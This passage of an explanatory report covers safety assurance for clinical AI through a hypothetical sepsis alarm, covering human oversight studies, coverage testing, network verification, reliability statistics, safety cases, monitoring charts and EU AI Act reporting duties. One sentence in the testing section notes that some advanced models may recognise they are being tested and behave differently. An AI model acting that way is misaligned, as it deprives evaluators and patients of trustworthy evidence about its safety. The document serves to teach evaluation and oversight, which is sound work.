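The best evidence that people can catch dangerous advice is *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 38 intensive care physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse played by a researcher, and a screen that recommended doses for patients with sepsis. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% including cases in which they asked for a senior opinion, but they also stopped 29% of the safe ones.

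The conditions favoured the physicians because the unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and each physician chose a dose before seeing the AI's. The on-screen explanations seem to have contributed little, because the physicians whose eye movements the team recorded did not look at them more when the advice was unsafe.

None of these experiments tested Alarm B's most dangerous error, which is failing to sound when it should. A doctor can reject an absurd dose on seeing it, but a nurse has no output to question when the alarm stays silent. To catch this error, staff must examine patients who have set off no alarm, and the experiments provide little evidence about how long busy staff will keep doing this.

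### Making oversight more effective

Nurses could record their own impression of a patient before they see the score, following the order Festor and colleagues used. This is practical on a scheduled round but would slow care in an emergency.

Another measure is to tell people when to be suspicious of the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians evaluated cases with advice from ChatGPT, half of which contained serious errors. One group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the plausible range was 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light was based on the average of ratings from three language models of different families. If those models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light may be green when the advice is wrong, which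 is also the weakness of voting.

Gaube and colleagues propose spreading oversight over several layers. A nurse can correct one alarm in real time. A developer or safety officer looks at results over weeks and can have the model retrained, while a compliance officer can enforce the hospital's legal duties. This approach suits Alarm B well because a nurse who sees one missed patient on a heart-slowing drug has little reason to suspect the alarm, but someone who reviews all 200 missed cases could notice that the patients take the same drug.

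Adding overseers can also lead each one to rely on the others. Gaube and colleagues turned their proposal into a template for recording who monitors what and who may intervene, and tried it on four uses of AI. In the hiring example, they found that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other.

### Safeguard or scapegoat

Supporters of human oversight regard it as a real safeguard, and perhaps the last one, because people can notice things the designers never considered. The physicians in the simulated ward prevented most of the dangerous doses. Even an alarm with excellent past performance will be used on patients unlike any in its training data, and a nurse can see that a patient looks grey and confused when neither fact is in the medical record.

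Critics reply that oversight often gives people responsibility without control. Gaube and colleagues cite Ben Green's argument that the mere presence of an overseer can create an illusion of control, and Madeleine Clare Elish's work on how blame moves from designers and organisations to individuals. For example, if a nurse answers 12 false alarms in a day and ignores the thirteenth, which is correct, an investigation could blame the nurse, although the maker chose the alarm threshold and the hospital decided how many nurses to employ.

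Nurses' oversight of the alarm counts as a safeguard on wards where they have the time, information and authority to intervene, and where someone has measured how often they catch errors. Stating in the manual that nurses remain responsible shifts blame without reducing the risk to patients. A maker that lowers its risk estimate because nurses oversee the alarm should have evidence that they remain vigilant on wards already using it, since they may check less once they trust it.

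## Evidence required before release

Before selling Alarm B, its maker has to show that the alarm detects sepsis as well as the risk estimate assumes, and that protective measures such as the "not assessed" message work. Most of the evidence for conventional software comes from checking the program and how engineers built it, but more of the evidence for a learned model has to come from measuring its performance on patients.

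### Evidence for conventional software

Engineers usually combine five kinds of evidence:

- **Traceability:** records link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.
- **Review:** people other than the programmer read the requirements, design and code.
- **Static analysis:** a tool examines the code without running it. It might warn that Alarm A uses a lactate value without checking that one exists.
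- **Structural coverage:** engineers measure how much of the code their tests have exercised.
- **Formal proof:** a mathematical argument shows that the program meets a precise specification for every possible input.

Two-way traceability between requirements and code reveals requirements that somebody forgot to implement and code that may do something nobody asked for.

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires more test coverage when a failure would be more serious. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the coverage measures, which were already in the standard's previous edition. Statement coverage means the tests run every statement at least once. Decision coverage means every decision comes out both true and false during testing. Software at level A, the most critical, also needs modified condition/decision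 coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision on its own.

Alarm A makes one such decision: it sounds if the heart rate is above 90 and lactate is above 2. Four tests are possible:

| Test | Heart rate above 90? | Lactate above 2? | Correct result | Result if the programmer typed "or" instead of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Alarm | Alarm |
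| 2 | Yes | No | Silence | Alarm |
| 3 | No | Yes | Silence | Alarm |
| 4 | No | No | Silence | Silence |

Tests 1 and 4 achieve decision coverage, but the alarm would pass both even with the typing error. Tests 1, 2 and 3 achieve MC/DC because tests 1 and 2 differ only in lactate, tests 1 and 3 differ only in heart rate, and the correct result changes each time. Either test 2 or test 3 would expose the error.

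Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) generally requires at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination requires 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues reported two expressions with 36 or more conditions in software from five airborne systems. At 100 tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years.

Full coverage would not reveal Alarm A's lactate fault. The program reads a missing result as zero, which counts as "not above 2", so a tester could complete tests 1 to 3 without leaving the lactate field empty. A test written from the requirement to show "not assessed" would find the fault. Engineers are therefore supposed to write tests from the requirements, then use coverage to find code that those tests did not reach. Hayhurst and colleagues quote guidance warning that people who write tests from the code tend to treat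 whatever the code does as correct. A tester who had seen the zero in Alarm A's code might expect the alarm to stay silent and record a pass when it did.

A formal proof for Alarm A could cover every heart rate and every lactate value, as well as a missing lactate result. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are tractable only if engineers design the system with them in mind. A proof also shows only that the system meets its specification, so it would miss the lactate fault if the specification did not mention missing results.

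### What carries over to a neural network

Suppose Alarm B's model is a neural network. The code around it fetches laboratory results, checks units and sends alerts, and all five kinds of evidence apply to that code as they do to Alarm A. They apply less well to the network:

| Evidence | What it can show about the network |
|---|---|
| Traceability | Links requirements to training data and test results, but not to individual numbers in the model |
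| Review | Finds problems in the data, the labels and the training program |
| Static analysis | Finds errors in the code that runs the model, but not in what the model learned |
| Structural coverage | Shows almost nothing |
| Formal proof | Proves some precisely stated properties of some networks |

Coverage fails as evidence because a neural network performs much the same calculations for every patient. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. Alarm B's maker could run the model on one healthy patient and report full coverage without learning whether it detects sepsis.

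Aviation regulators are trying to fill this gap with evidence about data and training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. A developer has to check that the data is complete, accurate and correctly labelled, measure performance on independent data, and estimate how well the model will handle new inputs. The developer also has to show that moving the model from the training computer to the aircraft's computer did not degrade its behaviour. Alarm B's maker could do a similar check by running the same patient data through the development and hospital versions and comparing the scores.

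*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft standard from SAE International and the European aviation standards body EUROCAE, would add a process for the learned part of a system and leave DO-178C in place for ordinary software. The two organizations aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE now gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

Neither the draft nor EASA treats the new evidence as a full replacement for the old. The draft covers only models that do not learn during use, and only functions up to level C, the third most critical. EASA will also exclude levels A and B at first. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), works case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and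 process, and test results. The FAA agreed to a way of showing compliance, but the function is at level D, and the pilot can ignore the network's advice. So far, regulators have dealt with the weaker evidence partly by restricting these systems to functions whose failure would be less serious.

### What network verification can prove

Formal proof has made more progress with neural networks than coverage has. A verification tool takes a network, a range of inputs and a statement about the output, and tries to prove that the statement is true for the whole range or to find a counterexample. Many tools calculate upper and lower limits on the values that each layer of the network could produce. If these limits are too wide to show whether the statement is true, the tool splits the input range into smaller pieces and tries again.

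*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compared 13 verification tools. The main set of problems included 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. Another set used networks for control tasks with two to six inputs, and the tools had to check safety properties over every state within set bounds. The competition also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but there the tools had to check whether changing some or all of an image's pixels could make the network misclassify it.

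Most of the image problems tested whether a network's answer stayed the same under small changes to the input, which does not show that the answer was right. For example, if Alarm B misses a sepsis patient on the heart-slowing drug, a tool might prove that the alarm would also miss every patient with very similar readings.

Even these limited proofs can be hard to obtain. One classifier, trained to resist small changes, labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, but a leading tool could prove that the label would stay correct under such changes for only 66.0%. On a wider version of the same network, the tool failed to reach an answer within 1,000 seconds for 14.3% of images. The competition's vision transformers, a more complex type of network, had only two or three layers because larger ones are difficult to verify.

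Verification tools can also be wrong. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect verdict or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner did so once while solving 3,164 problems, and the fourth-placed tool did so 94 times. Another difficulty is that many tools analyze exact arithmetic, while real computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues list a longer-term goal of producing proofs that others can check, which would reduce the need to trust the tools.

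Verification might work fairly well for Alarm B if its network is small and has few inputs. Its maker could use a tool to try to prove that the alarm always sounds when lactate is above 4 and temperature is above 39°C, whatever the heart rate. A counterexample with a slow heart rate would reveal the weakness even if nobody had thought of the drug. But no tool can prove that Alarm B sounds for every patient with sepsis, because nobody can describe all those patients as a range of readings, so the maker has to measure how often it sounds for them.

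### What testing can show about rare failures

Suppose a tester sends Alarm B 3,000 laboratory results, drawn at random from those it will receive in use, and it reads all of them correctly. Its failure rate might still be above zero, because the tester could have been lucky. If each result has a probability p of causing a failure, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

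(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of tests of this length would produce at least one failure.

Very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate. By the same rule, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. That is about 342,000 years for one copy of the program, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running in parallel.

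Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion for a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

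They also considered two possible shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear, record how quickly the failure rate falls, and predict reliability from the trend. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. The trend implied that reaching the target would require removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

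The other shortcut is to run several versions of a program and multiply their failure rates. This assumes that the versions fail independently, which engineers cannot test when the versions are very reliable. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If two versions failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test them for a century and probably never see it happen. They might then claim a joint failure rate 1,000 times lower than the real one.

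Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a more modest target or give up showing by experiment that they have met the original one. Their argument applies to extremely low failure rates and to systems that process inputs continuously. By their calculation, a system that receives one input a day could be tested to the same target in about 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second, although someone would have to check the answers that quickly.

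Other work on software reliability is consistent with this distinction. Littlewood finds in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. He warns that where measurement is possible, a developer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

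Alarm B's reliability is easier to test than flight software's because the alarm doesn't have to limit its misses to one sepsis case in a billion, and the hospital sees about 1,000 cases a year.

### Testing Alarm B against a required detection rate

Suppose the maker requires Alarm B to detect at least 80% of sepsis cases. If it detects 84% of the cases in a test, that may seem to settle the matter, but another group of patients would probably give a slightly different figure. The maker can allow for this by calculating a lower limit:

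Lower limit = d − 1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n)

Here d is the share of cases detected and n is the number of sepsis cases in the test. The result is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, which is a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The maker requires the lower limit to be at least 80%:

| Test | Cases detected | Share detected | Lower limit | Result |
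|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test | 168 of 200 | 84% | 78.9% | Fail |
| Larger test | 336 of 400 | 84% | 80.4% | Pass |
| One ethnic group in the larger test | 42 of 50 | 84% | 73.8% | Fail |

The small test contains too few cases to show whether Alarm B detects at least 80% of cases. The result for the ethnic group is also based on too few cases, so the maker cannot say whether the alarm works well enough for this group.

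The larger test needs about 8,000 patients because only 5% of the hospital's patients have sepsis. The hospital would take almost five months to treat that many. If the maker wanted 400 sepsis cases from the ethnic group alone, which accounts for one case in eight, it would need about 64,000 patients, or more than three years of admissions. The maker could instead collect records from several hospitals, or tell buyers that the evidence for this group is weaker.

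The maker should choose both the required rate and the formula before the test. If Alarm B had detected 335 of the 400 cases instead of 336, it would pass under the formula above, which would give a lower limit of 80.1%, but fail under the Wilson method, which is usually more accurate and would give 79.8%.

A good alarm can also fail by chance. If Alarm B's true detection rate is 84%, it will fail the 400-case test about four times in ten, so a maker that expects a rate only slightly above the requirement needs a larger test. The hospital's own figure of 800 cases detected out of 1,000 would also fail, because its lower limit is about 77.5%.

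The maker should count patients here, not hourly assessments. An unusual patient might cause the same error every time, so counting each assessment as an independent trial would make the limits look much more precise than they are.

### When a good test result misleads

A confidence limit accounts for chance in which patients entered the test, but not for mistakes in the maker's test design, which can make a precise result wrong.

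**The test patients differ from the hospital's patients.** Alarm B could detect 84% of cases in the test but far fewer on the new cardiac ward, where more patients take the heart-slowing drug. Testing more patients like those already in the test would narrow the confidence interval around 84% but wouldn't make that figure more relevant to the ward. Chatbots often have the same problem. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of them Google employees, note in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that real questions often differ dramatically from those in academic tests, and that users change how they ask as they gain experience.

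**Training data can overlap with test data.** A language model may score well on test questions because it memorized them in training. With Alarm B, a patient admitted twice might have one stay in the training records and the other in the test. The maker can prevent this by putting all of a patient's records in the same set.

**The maker reuses the test.** An alarm that detects exactly 80% of cases would pass the 400-case test by luck about 3% of the time. If the maker tried 20 such versions, each on new patients, the chance that at least one passed would be almost half. Using the same patients each time would make the results more alike, but the maker would still be choosing the version that happened to suit those patients. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) recommend a sealed set of cases that has never informed development.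 They warn that even a sealed set stops being independent once its results guide changes to the system.

If the maker chooses the alarm threshold after seeing the test scores, so that 336 of the 400 patients are detected, that result partly reflects fitting the threshold to those particular patients. The AI Act requires the maker to define its metrics before testing, and the maker should also set the threshold then, using other data.

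Some advanced models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in use.

These calculations also assume that testers know the right answer. Doctors can usually decide later whether one of Alarm B's patients had sepsis, even if they disagree about when it began. A system that writes discharge summaries is harder to test because the same case can have many acceptable summaries. Experts can read only a sample of what these systems write, so developers often use another AI model as a judge.

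AI judges can miss serious errors. In studies described by Abou Mrad and colleagues, they were little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. In an evaluation of a system that supports decisions about children's care, judges asked for a pass-or-fail verdict approved 89% to 100% of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe. In another study, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of possible errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A developer that relies on an AI judge therefore needs evidence about the judge as well as the product. This should include a random sample of the outputs the judge passed, since any errors it missed will be among those outputs.

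### Bringing the evidence together in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that explains how evidence supports the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For Alarm B, that evidence could include a test report, code reviews and a ward trial, which do not by themselves show that the alarm is safe. Engineers also record defeaters, which are reasons why part of the argument might be wrong.

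Alarm B's main claim could be that it is acceptably safe for prompting nurses to examine adults on general wards. A small part of the argument might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm detects at least 80% of sepsis cases | 336 of 400 detected, with a lower limit of 80.4% | Few test patients took heart-slowing drugs |
| The alarm works for each main ethnic group | Separate results for each group | One group had only 50 cases, with a lower limit of 73.8% |
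| Nurses know when the alarm cannot assess a patient | Traced requirements and tests of the "not assessed" message | The tests covered missing lactate but not missing temperature |
| Nurses still examine patients when the alarm is silent | Observations during a four-week ward trial | Nurses may check less often after several months |

Laying out the argument this way shows where it is weak. The result for the group with 50 cases does not support the second claim, so the maker must collect more data, limit the claim or explain why the remaining uncertainty is acceptable. The fourth claim depends on what nurses do after the trial, so the maker can support it only partly before release.

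Two published methods help developers build such arguments. AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York developed for machine learning, has six stages: setting the scope, deriving safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. The developer produces evidence and part of the argument at each stage. In the data stage, Alarm B's maker would have to argue that its records represent the patients on the wards, which might prompt someone to compare the drugs the two groups take.

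UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, covers the whole product. It requires a safety case and lists many topics the case must address, but it does not set a pass mark for performance. AMLAS would help more with Alarm B's model, while UL 4600 would also lead the maker to consider the nurses, the maintenance and the hospital's other software. The maker would have to adapt UL 4600, since much of it deals with vehicles.

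### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

Critics object that a safety case starts from the conclusion. A team whose job is to argue that Alarm B is safe will look for evidence that it is and may explain away evidence that it isn't. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) accepts much of this criticism and describes building a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning. It also lists overconfidence, groupthink and deference to authority among the biases likely to affect the process.

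*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) uses small drones to illustrate the weak arguments that can result. One is that a drone is safe because it has a collision avoidance system. This argument leaves out the weather and all other causes of accidents. Another is that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. By the 3/n rule, 100 successful flights show only that the failure rate on similar flights is probably below 3 in 100, and a rate near that limit would be far too high for an airline.

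Supporters reply that a team can counter the bias by searching systematically for defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* treats this search as the negative half of a safety case, alongside the positive argument. A developer can also be biased without writing a safety case. If the maker of Alarm B announced only that it had passed its tests, the maker could be engaging in the same wishful thinking, and outsiders would be less likely to notice.

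The reply is only partly convincing, because the team can also be biased in its choice of defeaters. It might record several weak doubts, answer them easily and appear more careful than it was. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about defeaters that inflate confidence and about numerical confidence scores that give an illusion of rigour. It proposes that teams record why they raised each defeater, what they assumed and how serious the consequences could be. The reasons matter most when a team dismisses a defeater, because reviewers can then check them. For example, if Alarm B's team dismissed the doubt about heart-slowing drugs by saying that few patients take them, a reviewer could ask the hospital pharmacy how many do.

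Such records help only if someone with enough knowledge and independence reads them. The maker could pay doctors and engineers from outside the project to look for defeaters, and judge their work by the problems they find rather than by whether Alarm B is released on time. This would cost more than an internal review and would not remove every bias, but the reviewers would have no reason to hope the system had no flaws.

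## Monitoring after release

Makers of conventional products learn about many faults from breakdowns and complaints. This works fairly well for Alarm A, because a programmer can reproduce the lactate fault from a single report and conclude that every hospital with that version has it.

The maker of Alarm B learns much less from one report. The alarm misses 200 sepsis cases a year even when it performs as promised, so another missed case could be normal or the first sign of a decline. The maker can tell which only from the rate of misses. A nurse who sees one or two missed cases a month can't tell that the hospital's total has doubled, so somebody has to count the misses across the whole hospital.

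Developers of ordinary software also monitor it in use, and by 2008 they had largely settled on automated methods, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). A hospital could use such tools to check that Alarm B's server is running, but not to detect that the alarm is missing more patients. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues think complaints and reports of serious events are unlikely to be enough on their own for monitoring generative AI in health care.

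### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

A hospital can watch the data going into a learned system, the results coming out, or what happens to the patients:

| | Example for Alarm B | Usual delay | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | Share of lactate results that are missing | Hours or days | Broken connections, changed units, new kinds of patient | An illness that no longer produces the usual readings |
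| **Outputs** | Number of alarms a day | Days | Sudden silence or a flood of alarms | Errors that leave the number of alarms about the same |
| **Outcomes** | Missed cases and false alarms | Weeks or months | A real fall in detection | Sepsis that nobody diagnosed |

The opening of the cardiac ward shows how much the choice of what to monitor matters. Detection fell from 80% to 60%, but a chart of Alarm B's inputs would show only somewhat slower heart rates, because the heart-slowing drug is not one of those inputs. The hospital could track prescriptions as well, but only if somebody had thought that drugs might affect the alarm.

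Output monitoring does little better. Alarm B normally sounds for 225 patients a month, which would fall to about 208. This drop is easy to overlook because the monthly count ordinarily varies by about 14 in either direction, but missed cases would rise from 17 a month to 33.

Counting outputs works better when the change is large. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alarm in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its patients and the alarm was producing false alerts, a problem that was apparent without confirmed diagnoses.

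Outcome monitoring measures what the hospital cares about most, but it depends on knowing which patients had sepsis. Laboratory cultures take days, and the final diagnosis may not be in the records until weeks after the patient goes home. A chart drawn in June may therefore describe patients treated in April. Dolin and colleagues, quoted by Rao and colleagues, describe correct answers after a system's release as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

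Finding the missed cases is the hardest part. Alarm B stays silent for about 1,440 patients a month, of whom 17 have sepsis. A doctor who reviewed 100 of these patients' records at random would find about one missed case. Reviewing only those who later received antibiotics, moved to intensive care or died is more efficient, but leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody recognised. The hospital can do both, as Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend for checking AI judges, and analyse the two samples separately, because pooling them would make the miss rate look far too high.

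### A control chart for Alarm B

A control chart separates ordinary variation from a change that deserves investigation. The hospital treats about 83 sepsis patients a month. If Alarm B still detects 80% of cases, the number of misses should vary around 17:

Expected misses = 83 × 0.2 = 16.6

Standard deviation = √(83 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 3.6

Upper limit = 16.6 + 3 × 3.6 ≈ 27.5

The standard deviation measures how far a month's count typically strays from the average, and engineers often set the limit at three standard deviations. Here, 28 or more misses in a month would trigger a review. How soon that happens depends on the size of the decline:

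| True detection rate | Expected misses a month | Chance that a month triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17 | About 1 in 425 |
| 75% | 21 | About 1 in 21 |
| 65% | 29 | About 2 in 3 |
| 60% | 33 | About 9 in 10 |

The chart is good at finding large declines and would cause a needless review about once in 35 years, but it is poor at finding small declines. If detection fell to 75%, the hospital would wait 21 months on average for a signal. By then the alarm would have missed about 90 more patients than expected. If one missed case in ten ends in serious harm, about nine more patients would be seriously harmed.

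Lowering the limit to 24 would reveal the fall to 75% in about one month in four. It would also trigger a needless review about every two and a half years, which many hospitals would probably accept.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, finds small declines sooner because it remembers earlier months. The hospital picks a reference value between the 17 misses it expects and the 21 it wants to detect, for example 19. Each month it adds the number of misses above 19 to a running total, or subtracts the number below 19, and never lets the total fall below zero:

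New total = the larger of 0 and (old total + misses − 19)

With a review at a total of 14, half a year might look like this:

| Month | Misses | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 3 |
| 2 | 18 | 2 |
| 3 | 23 | 6 |
| 4 | 21 | 8 |
| 5 | 20 | 9 |
| 6 | 24 | 14, which triggers a review |

No single month comes close to 28 misses, so the original chart would have shown nothing. The CUSUM would detect a fall to 75% after about eight months on average, compared with 21 for the original chart, with roughly the same rate of needless reviews. The two charts detect a fall to 65% about equally fast.

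Both charts assume that the number and kind of patients stay much the same. In a winter month with 110 sepsis cases, 22 misses would be normal, and the limit should rise to 35. Patients may also be harder to assess in some months than in others. A risk-adjusted CUSUM compares each result with what the hospital should expect for that patient. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite its use in tracking surgeons' performance. They also cite a related test that statisticians applied in retrospect to deaths after children's heart surgery in Bristol and among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered many of them.

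A chart can show that misses have increased, but not why. The patients may have changed, a laboratory may have replaced its equipment, or the doctors who review the records may have started to apply a broader definition of sepsis. Abou Mrad and colleagues discuss the same problem in AI judges, and suggest rescoring a fixed set of old cases as well as reviewing new ones. Alarm B's maker could run last year's patients through the current software. Different scores would mean that the software has changed. Otherwise, the cause is more likely to be the new patients, the data or the reviewers.

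### What practitioners find difficult

Rao and colleagues wrote their report, numbered AI 800-4, for NIST. They drew on three workshops in 2025, attended by 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a larger consortium, and on 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories, shown here with invented examples:

| Category | Question | Example for Alarm B |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Missed cases a month |
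| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Minutes when the server is down |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Time nurses take to answer an alarm |
| Security | Can anyone attack or misuse it? | Readings altered on the way to the alarm |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules that apply? | Use on a ward the instructions exclude |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Unnecessary antibiotics across many hospitals |

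The main gap across these categories is a lack of trusted guidelines on what to measure and which tools to use. Participants were also unsure what should happen after a monitor detects an anomaly. Alarm B's control chart would be of little use if nobody had the job of investigating the 28th missed case, or the authority to withdraw the alarm from a ward.

Monitoring is also difficult because developers often don't know how customers use their systems, and customers can't see inside the model. Neither group has much incentive to publish incidents, and some participants thought that current incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The news is unlikely to cover a quiet fall in detection at one hospital.

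The gaps and barriers in monitoring functionality include missing baselines, too few cases with known correct answers, and difficulty detecting drift. Alarm B's functionality is easier to monitor than that of many generative systems because its maker has a required detection rate and doctors can usually confirm the cases later.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. That is plausible, but the workshops were by invitation or for consortium members, and the counts reflect what people talked about rather than how much harm each problem causes, so the report is more useful as a list of unsolved problems than as a ranking.

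### Articles 72 and 73

In the EU, providers of high-risk AI systems will have a legal duty to look for declines in performance. The amended law, as reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, requires a post-market monitoring system that "actively and systematically" collects and analyses performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources. The provider uses the data to check that the AI system still meets the Act's requirements and, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and the risk.

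The monitoring system must follow a written plan that is part of the technical documentation. For Alarm B, the plan might state who confirms the sepsis cases, how often the hospital sends its counts, and how many misses trigger a review. Article 72 prescribes none of these details. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template. The rules start to apply to uses such as recruitment three months after that deadline, and to Alarm B almost a year after it. Alarm B's maker can add the new elements to the monitoring plan it already has under medical device law if the result is equally protective.

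Article 73 covers serious incidents. These include a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives these outer limits:

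| Incident | Latest report after the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) learns of it |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must investigate without delay, but until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. If Alarm B's maker retrained the model the day after a death and kept no copy of the old version, nobody could find out why the alarm had stayed silent.

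For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports only of fundamental rights infringements, since other incidents fall under device law. If a patient died after the device missed a case, the maker would report the death under device law. A much lower detection rate in one ethnic group might need a separate report under the AI Act.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would limit such reports to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. It is unclear whether a gap in sepsis detection is similar enough, and the draft leaves the space for a medical device example blank.

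The draft counts "significant drops in accuracy" and misclassifications among incidents and malfunctions. These must be reported if they lead, even indirectly, to one of the serious harms. For instance, a system may wrongly classify a patient as low risk, causing a doctor to overlook a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. On this reading, a single missed case could be a serious incident even if the system's overall accuracy was what the provider had promised. A decline in accuracy that has not yet seriously harmed anyone would not need to be reported.

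The reporting deadlines in Article 73 start when somebody becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that never looks for missed cases could go years without having to report one. Article 73 therefore depends on the monitoring that Article 72 requires.

The European Commission was due to issue final guidance on incidents by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September and took comments until November. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected a final version to apply from August 2026. After the EU postponed the rules, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

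### Sepsis alarms and device recalls

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) drew attention to unmonitored clinical AI. The study tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals were using, by comparing its scores with later diagnoses for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, while Epic's documents gave figures between 0.76 and 0.83. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and flagged 18% of all stays.

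This finding showed that a widely used alarm can miss most cases, and that a hospital may have to compare scores with outcomes to discover this. It was not evidence of drift, because nobody had measured the model the same way when the hospital installed it. Epic later replaced the model with version 2, which did much better in the four-site study of 2026, so the 2021 figures are now mainly of historical interest.

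Recalls give a broader but less precise picture. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 FDA-authorised devices. Sixty of them (about 6%) accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that testing before release missed faults that soon appeared in use. But the recalls concern whole devices, so the AI may not have caused them. A low number of later recalls would also be weak evidence that old models still work well, since a gradual decline in performance may never lead to a recall.

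*A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (2025) examined the FDA's main database of adverse-event reports and found it insufficient for judging whether AI devices are safe and effective. The database's categories suit events such as a broken part or an injured patient. A report that "the patient had sepsis and no alarm sounded" does not show whether the model, its data or the ward had changed.

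### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, analysed data from more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable, but the difference is large and the mileage is substantial.

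During the same year, its cars repeatedly drove into closed sections of freeway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing that Waymo made to the American road safety agency, gives the sequence:

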